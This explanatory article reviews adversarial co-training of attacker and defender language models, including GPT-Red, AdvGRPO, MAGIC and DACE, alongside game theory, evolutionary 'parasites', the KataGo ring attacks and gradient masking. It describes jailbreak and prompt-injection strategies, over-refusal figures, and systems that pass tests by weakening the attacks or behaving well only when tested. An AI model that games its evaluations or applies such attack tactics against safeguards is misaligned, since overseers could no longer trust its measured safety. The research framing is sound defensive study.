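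The best evidence that the attacker's learning helped the defender comes from a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They trained the same kind of defender against three attackers: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also use the tool, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests kept out of training. During this training, the attack success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found new attacks and fell as the defender learned to resist them. More elaborate attacks, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only after simple ones.

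### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on a collection of attacks that GPT-Red had generated, and GPT-Red had itself trained against older models. This is closer to taking turns, one model generation apart, than to training two models simultaneously. All the results that follow are OpenAI's own figures for its own model.

To test GPT-5.6 on stronger attacks than it had seen in training, the researchers measured how often each attack worked over several trials, then trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each main type of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with many tools. The range given earlier for GPT-5.6's resistance, just over 50% to 89%, comes from these held-out sets.

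These tests are demanding, but GPT-Red wrote the attacks on both sides of the split. Its weak and strong attacks may share tactics, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks from a different source. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the public challenge, which did come from a different source, but nobody had revised those attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same challenge scenarios and could practise on each one first. Its success rate fell with each version, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The largest single improvement that Wallace and colleagues mention was against attacks that use imitated reasoning, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had no training on attacks from strong automated attackers, but it is also several versions older, so the whole difference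 can't be attributed to GPT-Red.

In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker became far more successful against GPT-5.6-Terra after training against that model, so robustness to GPT-Red evidently doesn't rule out weaknesses elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 family that an attacker can learn to exploit.

### Why joint training can be unstable

In co-training, the opponent keeps changing, so an update that suited it a moment ago may now be wrong. For example, if the attacker starts using role play, the defender may learn to refuse all fiction. When the attacker switches to another kind of attack, the defender is worse at writing stories and no safer against the new attack. Paulus and colleagues suggest that their models overfitted to recent changes of this kind when trained without weight averaging.

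They also had trouble with **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with the average of a group written for the same prompt. When they used it in AdvGame instead of learning from pairs of answers, the defender's rewards swung up and down and then declined. They say better settings or rewards might fix this.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Microsoft researchers introduce AdvGRPO, a method that changes several things at once. According to the June 2026 abstract, it makes GRPO viable for co-training.

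The attacker first trains alone against a frozen defender. If both start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because learning to resist weak attacks is easier than learning to produce strong ones. After this initial phase, the two models alternate, each training for ten steps while the other is frozen.

The attacker also gets several scores. GPT-4.1, the judge, rates how far the defender's answer fulfils the harmful goal. It separately rates the attack prompt for coherence, for keeping to the goal and for following the assigned strategy. A failed attack can still score well on its prompt, which gives the attacker something to learn from when successes are rare.

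AdvGRPO normalises each score within the group before adding them up. The made-up example below shows why the order matters.

| Attack | Success score | Prompt score | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.95 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.48 | −1.05 | −2 |

If the scores are added before normalising, the prompt score hardly matters because it varies so little. Normalising each score first gives them equal influence, but that can also be a mistake. A gap of 0.04 in the prompt score may be only noise in the judge's ratings, yet after normalising it counts as much as the difference between success and failure.

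The researchers then removed these changes one by one and trained each version three times. The figures are again the share of attacks that succeeded, and "±" marks the standard deviation between runs.

| Version of AdvGRPO | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 |
| Scores added before normalising | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |
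| Attacker not trained first | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |

Every version trained stably, so none of these changes explains why GRPO worked here. The judge and the weight-update method also differ from those in AdvGame, and either might explain why only one project had trouble. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also judges stability mainly by the defender's helpfulness, which stayed high, while Paulus and colleagues looked at the rewards of both sides.

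The full method was the safest on average, but with three runs per version and such large spreads, the differences could easily be chance. A stronger attacker also seems to have helped. In the main experiments, the defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 31.7% for the defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

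### The cost to ordinary usefulness

A model trained against thousands of disguised attacks may start refusing harmless requests, which is called **over-refusal**. The usual test for it is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, for example, includes questions like how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The score is the share of these prompts that the model answers.

The three methods below all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell shows the figure before and after co-training. Paulus and colleagues tested the first two methods, one of their own and one from a rival group.

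| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 69.6% → 41.1% | 100% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

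*Learning to Attack and Defend* claims higher XSTest scores than both rivals, but it took the rivals' scores from Paulus and colleagues, who scored answers differently. The untrained model's scores already differed by 13 points between the two sets of tests. None of the methods changed its starting model's XSTest score much. A drawback is clearer on the WildJailbreak prompts, where the stronger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer but also made it refuse more than a tenth of the harmless ones.

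One reason may be that AdvGRPO passes harmless requests to the defender unchanged during training, whereas the attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame disguise some of them to look suspicious. AdvGRPO's defender therefore gets little practice with harmless prompts that look like attacks.

How often the trained system refuses harmless prompts also depends on the model. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, yet its XSTest score rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Someone who ran only XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal had fallen. For Self-RedTeam on the same Llama model, Liu and colleagues report that 93.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts were answered, while Paulus and colleagues, who trained their own copy with the published code, got 72.8%. Liu and colleagues' version without private reasoning answered only 52.8%.

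Tests of knowledge and reasoning can miss this over-refusal altogether, because a model can keep its abilities and still refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. AdvGame's Llama defender scored 69.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 69.3% before training. Tan and colleagues likewise found little change in their defenders' results in coding, science and mathematics.

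## How co-training can go in circles or stall

A co-trained defender usually gets better at resisting its current attacker, but it may do so by replacing one fault with another. The two sides can then repeat the same exchange for as long as training lasts. Training can also stall when one side always wins, because neither side then has anything to learn from. Small games can show how both problems happen.

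### Circles in the smallest game

Suppose one player controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone. In gradient training, each player repeatedly moves its own number a little in the direction that helps it:

new x = x − h·y

new y = y + h·x

If the step size h is 0.1 and the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, the first step gives x = 1 and y = 0.1, and the second gives x = 0.99 and y = 0.2. While x is positive, y rises. A positive y pushes x down past 0, and a negative x then pulls y back down. The pair goes round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

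It also moves outwards. The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With a step size of 0.1, that is an increase of about 0.5% per step, or a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow this down. With a step size of 0.01, one circle takes about 628 steps and ends about 3% further out. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) gives this game as an example of one in which simultaneous gradient steps diverge at any learning rate.

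If the players take turns instead, so that the second player responds to the new value of x, the quantity x² + y² − h·xy stays exactly constant. The pair then follows a nearly circular closed loop, so it no longer moves outwards but never converges to the equilibrium.

### A system that can guard only one weak region

Suppose a small driving model can learn to handle either wet bends or icy junctions, but retraining on one makes it forget the other. If it handles wet bends well, the generator learns to produce icy junctions, and the model fails every test. The developers retrain it on icy junctions and the failures stop, but it now handles wet bends badly. The generator switches to wet bends, and the model fails every test again. Retraining on wet bends returns the model to where it started. It always has one of the two weaknesses, even though both the model and the generator learn successfully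 at every step.

This is the xy game in another form. Let the generator choose a bend with probability ½ + x, and let the model guard the bends with probability ½ + y. A test fails when it falls in the unguarded region, which happens with probability

½ − 2xy

The generator gains by lowering xy and the model gains by raising it. At equilibrium, both choose evenly between the two regions and half of the tests fail, so the model would be unsafe even if training reached that point. The model would need some way to handle both regions at once, such as a larger network or training data that keeps the old failures.

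Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, study games like this one, where each side chooses from a fixed list of options. They prove that if the sides take turns adjusting their strategies in small enough steps, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. For the driving example, with a step size of 0.1, their bound guarantees that after 7,500 turns neither side could change the failure rate by more than one percentage point by switching strategy against the other's average.

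The guarantee doesn't extend to the latest strategies. Nan and colleagues describe a game with two options per side in which the latest strategies never settle at an equilibrium, no matter how someone tunes the step size. Developers normally release the latest version of a model. To use the average in the driving example, they would have to keep many saved versions and pick one at random for each drive. Averaging the networks' weights would not generally have the same effect.

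A success rate that rises and falls during training, as GPT-Red's did, is therefore not clear evidence of progress unless the defender also improves on tests kept out of training. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attack and defence programs that adapted to each other for eight generations, once on a driving platform and once on a humanoid robot. The two sides traded wins, and some failures persisted despite adaptation. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attack programs began targeting the new defence itself. One run per platform is too little to show whether the defences were improving overall.

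### What damps the rotation

Researchers have studied this circling most closely in GANs. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) analysed a GAN with only two parameters. Every real example is the number 0. The generator's parameter is the single number it outputs, and the discriminator's is the slope by which it multiplies its input. The slope pushes the generator's output towards 0, but it is steepest when the output reaches 0, so the output overshoots. The slope must then reverse before it can push the output back, and the output overshoots again from the other side.

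One remedy is a **gradient penalty**, which charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the xy game, a penalty of y²/2 on the second player changes its step to

new y = y + h(x − y)

so y now shrinks a little at every step. Another of the remedies that Mescheder and colleagues analysed is to add random noise to the examples.

Another approach is to change how the players take their steps. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, worked out when several such methods converge. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, find the direction they would move from there, and then take the real step in that direction from their original position. The table compares the methods on the xy game, starting at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium with a step size of 0.1.

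| Training method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Both step at once, with the penalty on y | 0.01 |

Zhang and Yu also examined momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. In the games they studied, training with momentum never converges when the players step at the same time. When they take turns, it converges only under certain conditions. One is that at least one player has negative momentum, so that each of that player's steps partly undoes the previous one. Ordinary neural-network training usually uses positive momentum.

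These results depend on strong assumptions. Zhang and Yu's conditions apply to games as simple as xy, except that each player can control many numbers. Mescheder and colleagues prove that gradient penalties work for more general GANs, but only if the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, the discriminator can detect any departure from it, the steps are small, and training starts close to the equilibrium. They also show that Wasserstein GANs need not converge when the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. WOGAN uses this type of GAN, so its GAN has no general guarantee of convergence, although such GANs often work well in practice.

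Proofs of local convergence only cover training that starts close to the equilibrium, and training from further away can diverge. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved local convergence for a newer loss function with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real examples alone, but a network they trained this way quickly diverged. Training was stable once they also penalised the gradient at generated examples. They suggest that early in training, when the generated examples are still far from the real ones, a penalty at the real ones does little to control the discriminator elsewhere.

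A gradient penalty is harder to apply to a system and its test generator than to a GAN. The penalty works in a GAN because developers know in advance that the discriminator's slope should end up at 0 on the real data. Nobody knows the equivalent for a driving model. Developers can penalise the model for drifting from its original version, which also damps its movement, but the original version has the faults they are trying to fix.

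### When every test earns the same reward

Suppose a generator writes a batch of eight tests and gets a reward of 1 for each test the system fails and 0 for each test it passes. The learning signal for each test is its reward minus the batch's average reward.

| System failures in the batch | Average reward | Signal for a test that caused a failure | Signal for a test that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
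| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If none of the eight tests causes a failure, or if all eight do, every signal is 0. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help because there is no variation to rescale.

Learning slows down long before it stops. If each test independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance that a batch of eight contains both outcomes is

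1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is one half, 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1% and 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

The system stops learning too, because it gets the maximum score on every test. The training log then shows no failures, as it would for a system without faults. Any other part of the generator's reward still affects the generator, though. For example, a penalty for drifting from ordinary text would pull a generator that never succeeds back towards ordinary prompts, which are even less likely to cause a failure.

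A graded score keeps co-training from stalling as long as some unsuccessful tests come closer to causing a failure than others. Otherwise, the generator needs to train against a system that its tests can sometimes cause to fail.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into these problems decades before anyone co-trained language models. Their programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat.

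In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Danny Hillis used this method to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that would sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best one known, from 1969, used 60.

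When Hillis scored evolving sorting networks on ordinary test cases, the population tended to settle on designs that were hard to improve by small changes. Most of the testing was also wasted, since the networks soon passed nearly all the cases. He therefore evolved a second population, which he called parasites, each a small group of test cases. The two populations shared a grid, and each network faced the parasites at its own location. Networks scored by sorting the parasites' test cases correctly, and parasites scored when networks failed to sort them.

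The best network evolved without parasites used 65 comparisons, and the best evolved with them used 61. When many networks shared a weakness, the parasites that exploited it multiplied, so the networks could not keep that weakness. Hillis could also check a finished network completely without relying on the parasites, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. Testers of language models have no such complete check.

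Without such a check, contest scores can be misleading. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack (2001) studied this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, using players that were just numbers. In the simplest version, the larger number wins. Selection used only contest results, but the experimenters could see the numbers, so they knew how good each player really was. If both populations get worse at the same rate, each still wins about half of its contests, so the scores look steady throughout the decline. And if one population gets so far ahead that all its members always win, they all score the same, and selection can no longer favor the better ones. Random changes then make them worse until the other population catches up.

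John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock (2004), in *Combating Coevolutionary Disengagement by Reducing Parasite Virulence*, looked for a way to prevent this **disengagement**, in which one side always wins and neither learns. They stopped giving the highest reward to the parasites that won most often. Their formula is

reward = 2s/v − (s/v)²

where s is a parasite's number of wins as a share of the highest number in its generation, and v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when s equals v. If v is 1, more wins are always better. If v is 0.75, a parasite with three-quarters of the top number of wins earns 1, while the top parasite earns only 0.89, the same as one with half as many wins. The population therefore keeps some tests that its opponents can pass. In their simulations, moderate values of v made disengagement less common.

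ACE, which favours inputs that crash some candidate programs but not others, relies on a similar idea. Cartlidge and Bullock's reward has to be in place before the stall begins, because once every parasite wins every contest, they all have the same s and earn the same reward, whatever v is. The formula also reduces the reward for the most damaging tests, which are often the ones a tester most wants to see.

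Overfitting to a single opponent is another familiar problem. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose evolving attacks on language models and the safeguards against them as two populations, and scoring each member against the whole opposing population. They have not yet tried this on language models.

### How a weak Go player beat KataGo

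The most detailed record of repeated attack and repair comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights.

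A new adversary would almost always have lost to KataGo at full strength, which would have given it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough. They could also adjust KataGo's strength by changing its number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The adversary was trained with KataGo's method, in which the network also learns to predict outcomes such as who will own each point on the board, so it could learn something even from a lost game.

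The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

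The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program and got a different adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games against an unpatched KataGo at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it isn't good at Go in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

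### New defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games, 0.08% at first, started from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original ring adversary soon stopped working and at one point won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

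In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest with later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated between training the 2022 version and training an adversary for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness. The table includes earlier results from Wang and colleagues. Its last column shows the computing power used to train the adversary, including any adversary it started from, as a share of that used to train its opponent.

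| Opponent | Adversary | Opponent's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
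| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training the vision transformer's adversary seems to take a lot of compute only in comparison with the transformer's own training, which took little. The adversary's success suggests that the convolutional design does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does.

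In the new "gift" attack, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring adversary for only 293 more GPU-days, and it won 75% of games against the May version.

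### What the patches fixed

Training KataGo on a known attack worked well every time. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, mentions this success against fixed attacks as the one positive sign. But KataGo didn't learn a general rule that would also protect it from the next variation. A human can defend against several of the ring attacks in the same way, by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring falls. The separately trained ring attack requires a different but equally simple defence, which is to avoid filling the last empty point next to one's own stones.

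Unlike the driving model with two weak regions, the nine rounds did not go in circles. Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every version of KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included the old games. However, KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained ring adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training stopped helping. Giving KataGo 16 times as many visits also reduced the May 2024 adversary's win rate, but only from 75% to 56%. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against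 them.

The nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version won 66% of games against the final one at 4,096 visits. This is a little surprising, as Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to make robust. The adversary can only make legal moves, and playing well doesn't have to conflict with resisting attacks. In most other settings, attackers have more options. But all of these programs learned by self-play, and the adversaries could practise freely against frozen copies of them, so the results may not carry over to systems that learn in other ways or limit an attacker's attempts.

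An adversary's low success rate in a single round was also a poor guide to how robust KataGo had become. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer. But the ninth-round adversary later beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

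## How tests can weaken while the scores improve

The Go adversaries that got stuck during training made KataGo look safer than it was. The same can happen when developers co-train language models. Suppose the share of tests that cause a failure falls from 10% to 2% during a training run. The system may have improved, the generator may have become worse, or the system may have learned to behave well only on tests. Any of these would lower the failure rate, and more than one can happen in the same run.

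The training rewards don't favour the first explanation over the others. A co-trained system earns its reward whenever it passes a test, even if it passes only because the test was weak.

### When the system spoils the attack

The clearest example comes from image classifiers, where the generator is usually a formula rather than a learned model. The attacker may change each pixel of a photograph by a small amount ε and wants the classifier to name the wrong object. The classifier's loss, L, measures how wrong its answer is. A one-step attack calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

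attacked image = image + ε · sign(gradient of L)

Developers train the classifier to label the attacked images correctly, computing new attacks as it changes. The attack formula assumes that if the loss starts to rise in some direction, it keeps rising. The classifier can therefore do well in training either by becoming robust or by making this assumption false.

In a simple example, an attacker can brighten or darken a one-pixel image by up to 1. There are two possible labels, so the classifier is wrong when the loss exceeds about 0.69. The loss for the original image is 0.2. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit until the change reaches 0.1, then rises at a rate of 3 per unit. An attack that follows the gradient at the original image darkens the pixel. This raises the loss only to 0.3, so the classifier passes. Brightening the pixel fully would have raised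 the loss to 2.89 and caused an error. An attack that started from a random brightness would find this error 45% of the time, because brightening the pixel raises the loss in 45% of the allowed range.

This is **gradient masking**, in which the errors remain but the gradient no longer leads to them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) found it in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One-step attacks caused errors on about 70% of images for an ordinary network, but only about 27% for one trained on such attacks. The trained network's error rate rose to about 65% when the attack took a small random step before calculating the gradient. Attacks computed on other networks also caused more errors in it than one-step attacks computed on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to make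 the attacks weak instead of learning to resist strong ones. Weakening the attacks was a genuine way to minimise the training loss, so the training had not malfunctioned.

Tests can weaken suddenly during training. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter used one-step attacks with random starting points to train a classifier for small images in six minutes. It labelled 45% of images correctly under a much stronger attack that takes many small steps. With less suitable settings, however, accuracy under the stronger attack could collapse to 0% while the classifier did very well against the one-step attack. They called this **catastrophic overfitting** and could detect it by occasionally running the stronger attack on a few training images. They stopped training when accuracy dropped.

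Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that random starting points don't prevent the collapse when the attacker can make larger changes. To prevent it, they add a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points similar, which makes the one-step formula more accurate.

Gradient masking has also misled people evaluating finished defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Developers now commonly train and test classifiers with many-step attacks that recalculate the gradient at each step, so a small dip in the loss near the original image matters less. One-step training is still useful because it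 takes little compute, but its results need to be checked with a stronger attack.

Most of the language-model attackers described so far learn from scores without using the target's gradients, so hiding those gradients doesn't hinder them. But their rewards depend on the target's answers, so a defender can affect how well its attacker learns.

### What happened to the MAGIC attacker

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) co-trained separate attacker and defender models. The attacker first learned from worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite harmful requests. The two models then took turns learning, with 15 training steps each. When the defender was a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share of WildGuardTest's disguised harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 36.5% to 2.3%.

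To see how the attacker was developing, Wen and colleagues ran saved versions of both models against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then struggled to find more effective attacks. The researchers interpreted this as the game reaching an equilibrium.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, also tested MAGIC's attacker on four models besides the defender: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1, Mistral and the original Qwen2.5, from which the defender had started. Their own method, DACE, rewards the attacker for using neglected kinds of attack and replays old attacks to the defender. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests, once each, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The percentages are the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

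| Attacker | Against its own defender | Average on the four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% on MAGIC's, 10.3% on DACE's | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 67.7% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker had become weaker in general. It did worse than the untrained attacker on all four of the other models, and its success rate on Mistral had dropped from 58.3% to 11.5%. Its success rate in MAGIC's own game had also halved since step 150, which would look like progress for the defender to anyone who saw only that result.

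The defender had also improved. DACE's final attacker succeeded on 86.7% of requests against the original Qwen model but only 16.3% against MAGIC's defender. Still, 16.3% is more than four times the rate MAGIC's final attacker achieved against the same defender.

The final attackers from MAGIC and DACE succeeded at similar rates against their own defenders, 3.8% and 5.3%, but DACE's attacker succeeded almost five times as often against the other models. An attacker with a low success rate against its own defender may therefore be either strong or weak.

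Yu and colleagues had a reason to want MAGIC to look worse than their new method, although six of the paper's nine authors also worked on MAGIC. They reran MAGIC with their own warm-up examples, and the defender's scores on the main safety tests were within 0.75 percentage points of the published ones. This check covers only the defender, and all the attacker results come from single training runs. MAGIC's published settings stop training early, at step 200, so the attacker from step 300 had trained longer than those settings allow. It is unclear whether the decline started before or after step 200.

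The MAGIC paper reports that its attacker transferred well, with success rates averaging 47.3% on the same four models. Yu and colleagues list identical figures and say that this attacker was trained without the warm-up on worked examples. Its good result therefore doesn't contradict the later decline of the attacker trained with the full method.

Even in the earlier result, the trained attacker already succeeded slightly less often than the untrained one against MAGIC's defender, on 9.0% of requests compared with 10.5%. By step 300, switching back to the untrained attacker would have almost tripled the success rate, which should be impossible at an equilibrium. GPT-4o's verdicts are not the same as the training rewards, so this doesn't strictly disprove an equilibrium, but the attacker seems more likely to have been stuck.

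MAGIC's safety guarantee depends on reaching an equilibrium in which the defender gives its best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. This is a stricter kind of equilibrium than the one Self-RedTeam uses. If a refusal always counts as safe, a defender at this equilibrium never gives an answer that the scorer rates as unsafe. But training only improves the defender's answers to prompts it receives, so when the attacker stops finding weaknesses, the defender is no longer trained on the prompts that would expose them.

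### Why the attacker became weak

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to strategy collapse, in which the attacker relies on a few kinds of rewrite that used to earn high rewards. Their measurements only partly support this. They sorted attacks into 120 combinations of risk category and style. In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 55 combinations and DACE's covered 106. However, entropy, which also accounts for how often each combination appears, was 3.382 for MAGIC and 3.457 for DACE, equivalent to using about 29 and 32 combinations equally often.

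The attacks' average similarity in meaning was also nearly the same, at 0.331 for MAGIC and 0.326 for DACE. Such small differences can't easily explain why the two attackers' success rates on the other models were as far apart as 14.3% and 67.7%. The comparison is rough, because DACE's attacker labels each attack with the combination it is using, while MAGIC's attacks had to be labelled afterwards. The 120 combinations may also be too broad to show that the attacker was repeating one trick.

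MAGIC's attacker did worse than the untrained attacker even against its own defender, so it had not simply specialised in beating that defender. Another possible cause is a lack of useful rewards. MAGIC compares four attacks on each request. If each has a 3.8% chance of success, all four fail about 86% of the time, and when they do, the attacker can learn only from smaller differences in reward.

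Some of those differences may have taught it the wrong thing. With MAGIC's published weights, and leaving out a bonus for correct formatting, an attack based on a harmful request earns:

- 1.5 if the defender gives a harmful answer
- −0.5 if the defender gives a safe answer without refusing
- −1.5 if the defender refuses

The reward formula depends on whether the original request was harmful, and nothing in it checks that the rewritten version still is. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p and otherwise meets a refusal. Its average reward is

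1.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 3p − 1.5

If the attacker instead makes the request harmless and the defender answers it, the attacker gets −0.5. This is the better choice whenever p is below one third, so as the defender improves, the attacker can do better by no longer attacking. That would produce low success rates on every model, as at step 300, but it is only a possibility suggested by the formula. Reading a sample of the final attacks would show whether they still asked for anything harmful.

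Liu and colleagues guard against this in Self-RedTeam with a separate reward for keeping the original intent. The concern is realistic because, when they trained an attacker against a frozen defender, the attacker's rewrites became noticeably less faithful to the original requests.

### Why other projects found the opposite

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker trained against a frozen opponent narrowed its range of tactics. Liu and colleagues estimate that its variety was equivalent to using 1.9 tactics equally often, compared with 4.6 for the co-trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained alone were more likely to settle on a few strategies. These attackers worked mainly against the defender they had trained against. In a co-training experiment, by contrast, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of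 the defender.

The reports are partly about different things, since Liu and colleagues measured the variety of the attacks, not their success on models outside the game, and varied attacks can all be weak. An attacker that has narrowed against a frozen defender usually keeps a high success rate, so nobody would conclude that the defender is safe. But when an attacker has become weak against a learning defender, its low success rate is easy to mistake for safety.

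The number of opponents an attacker faces may matter as much as whether those opponents learn. MAGIC's attacker faced a single defender, as did the early GPT-Red attackers, which often narrowed their range of attacks. GPT-Red itself faced many defenders. Its practice runs also made it more likely to earn any reward.

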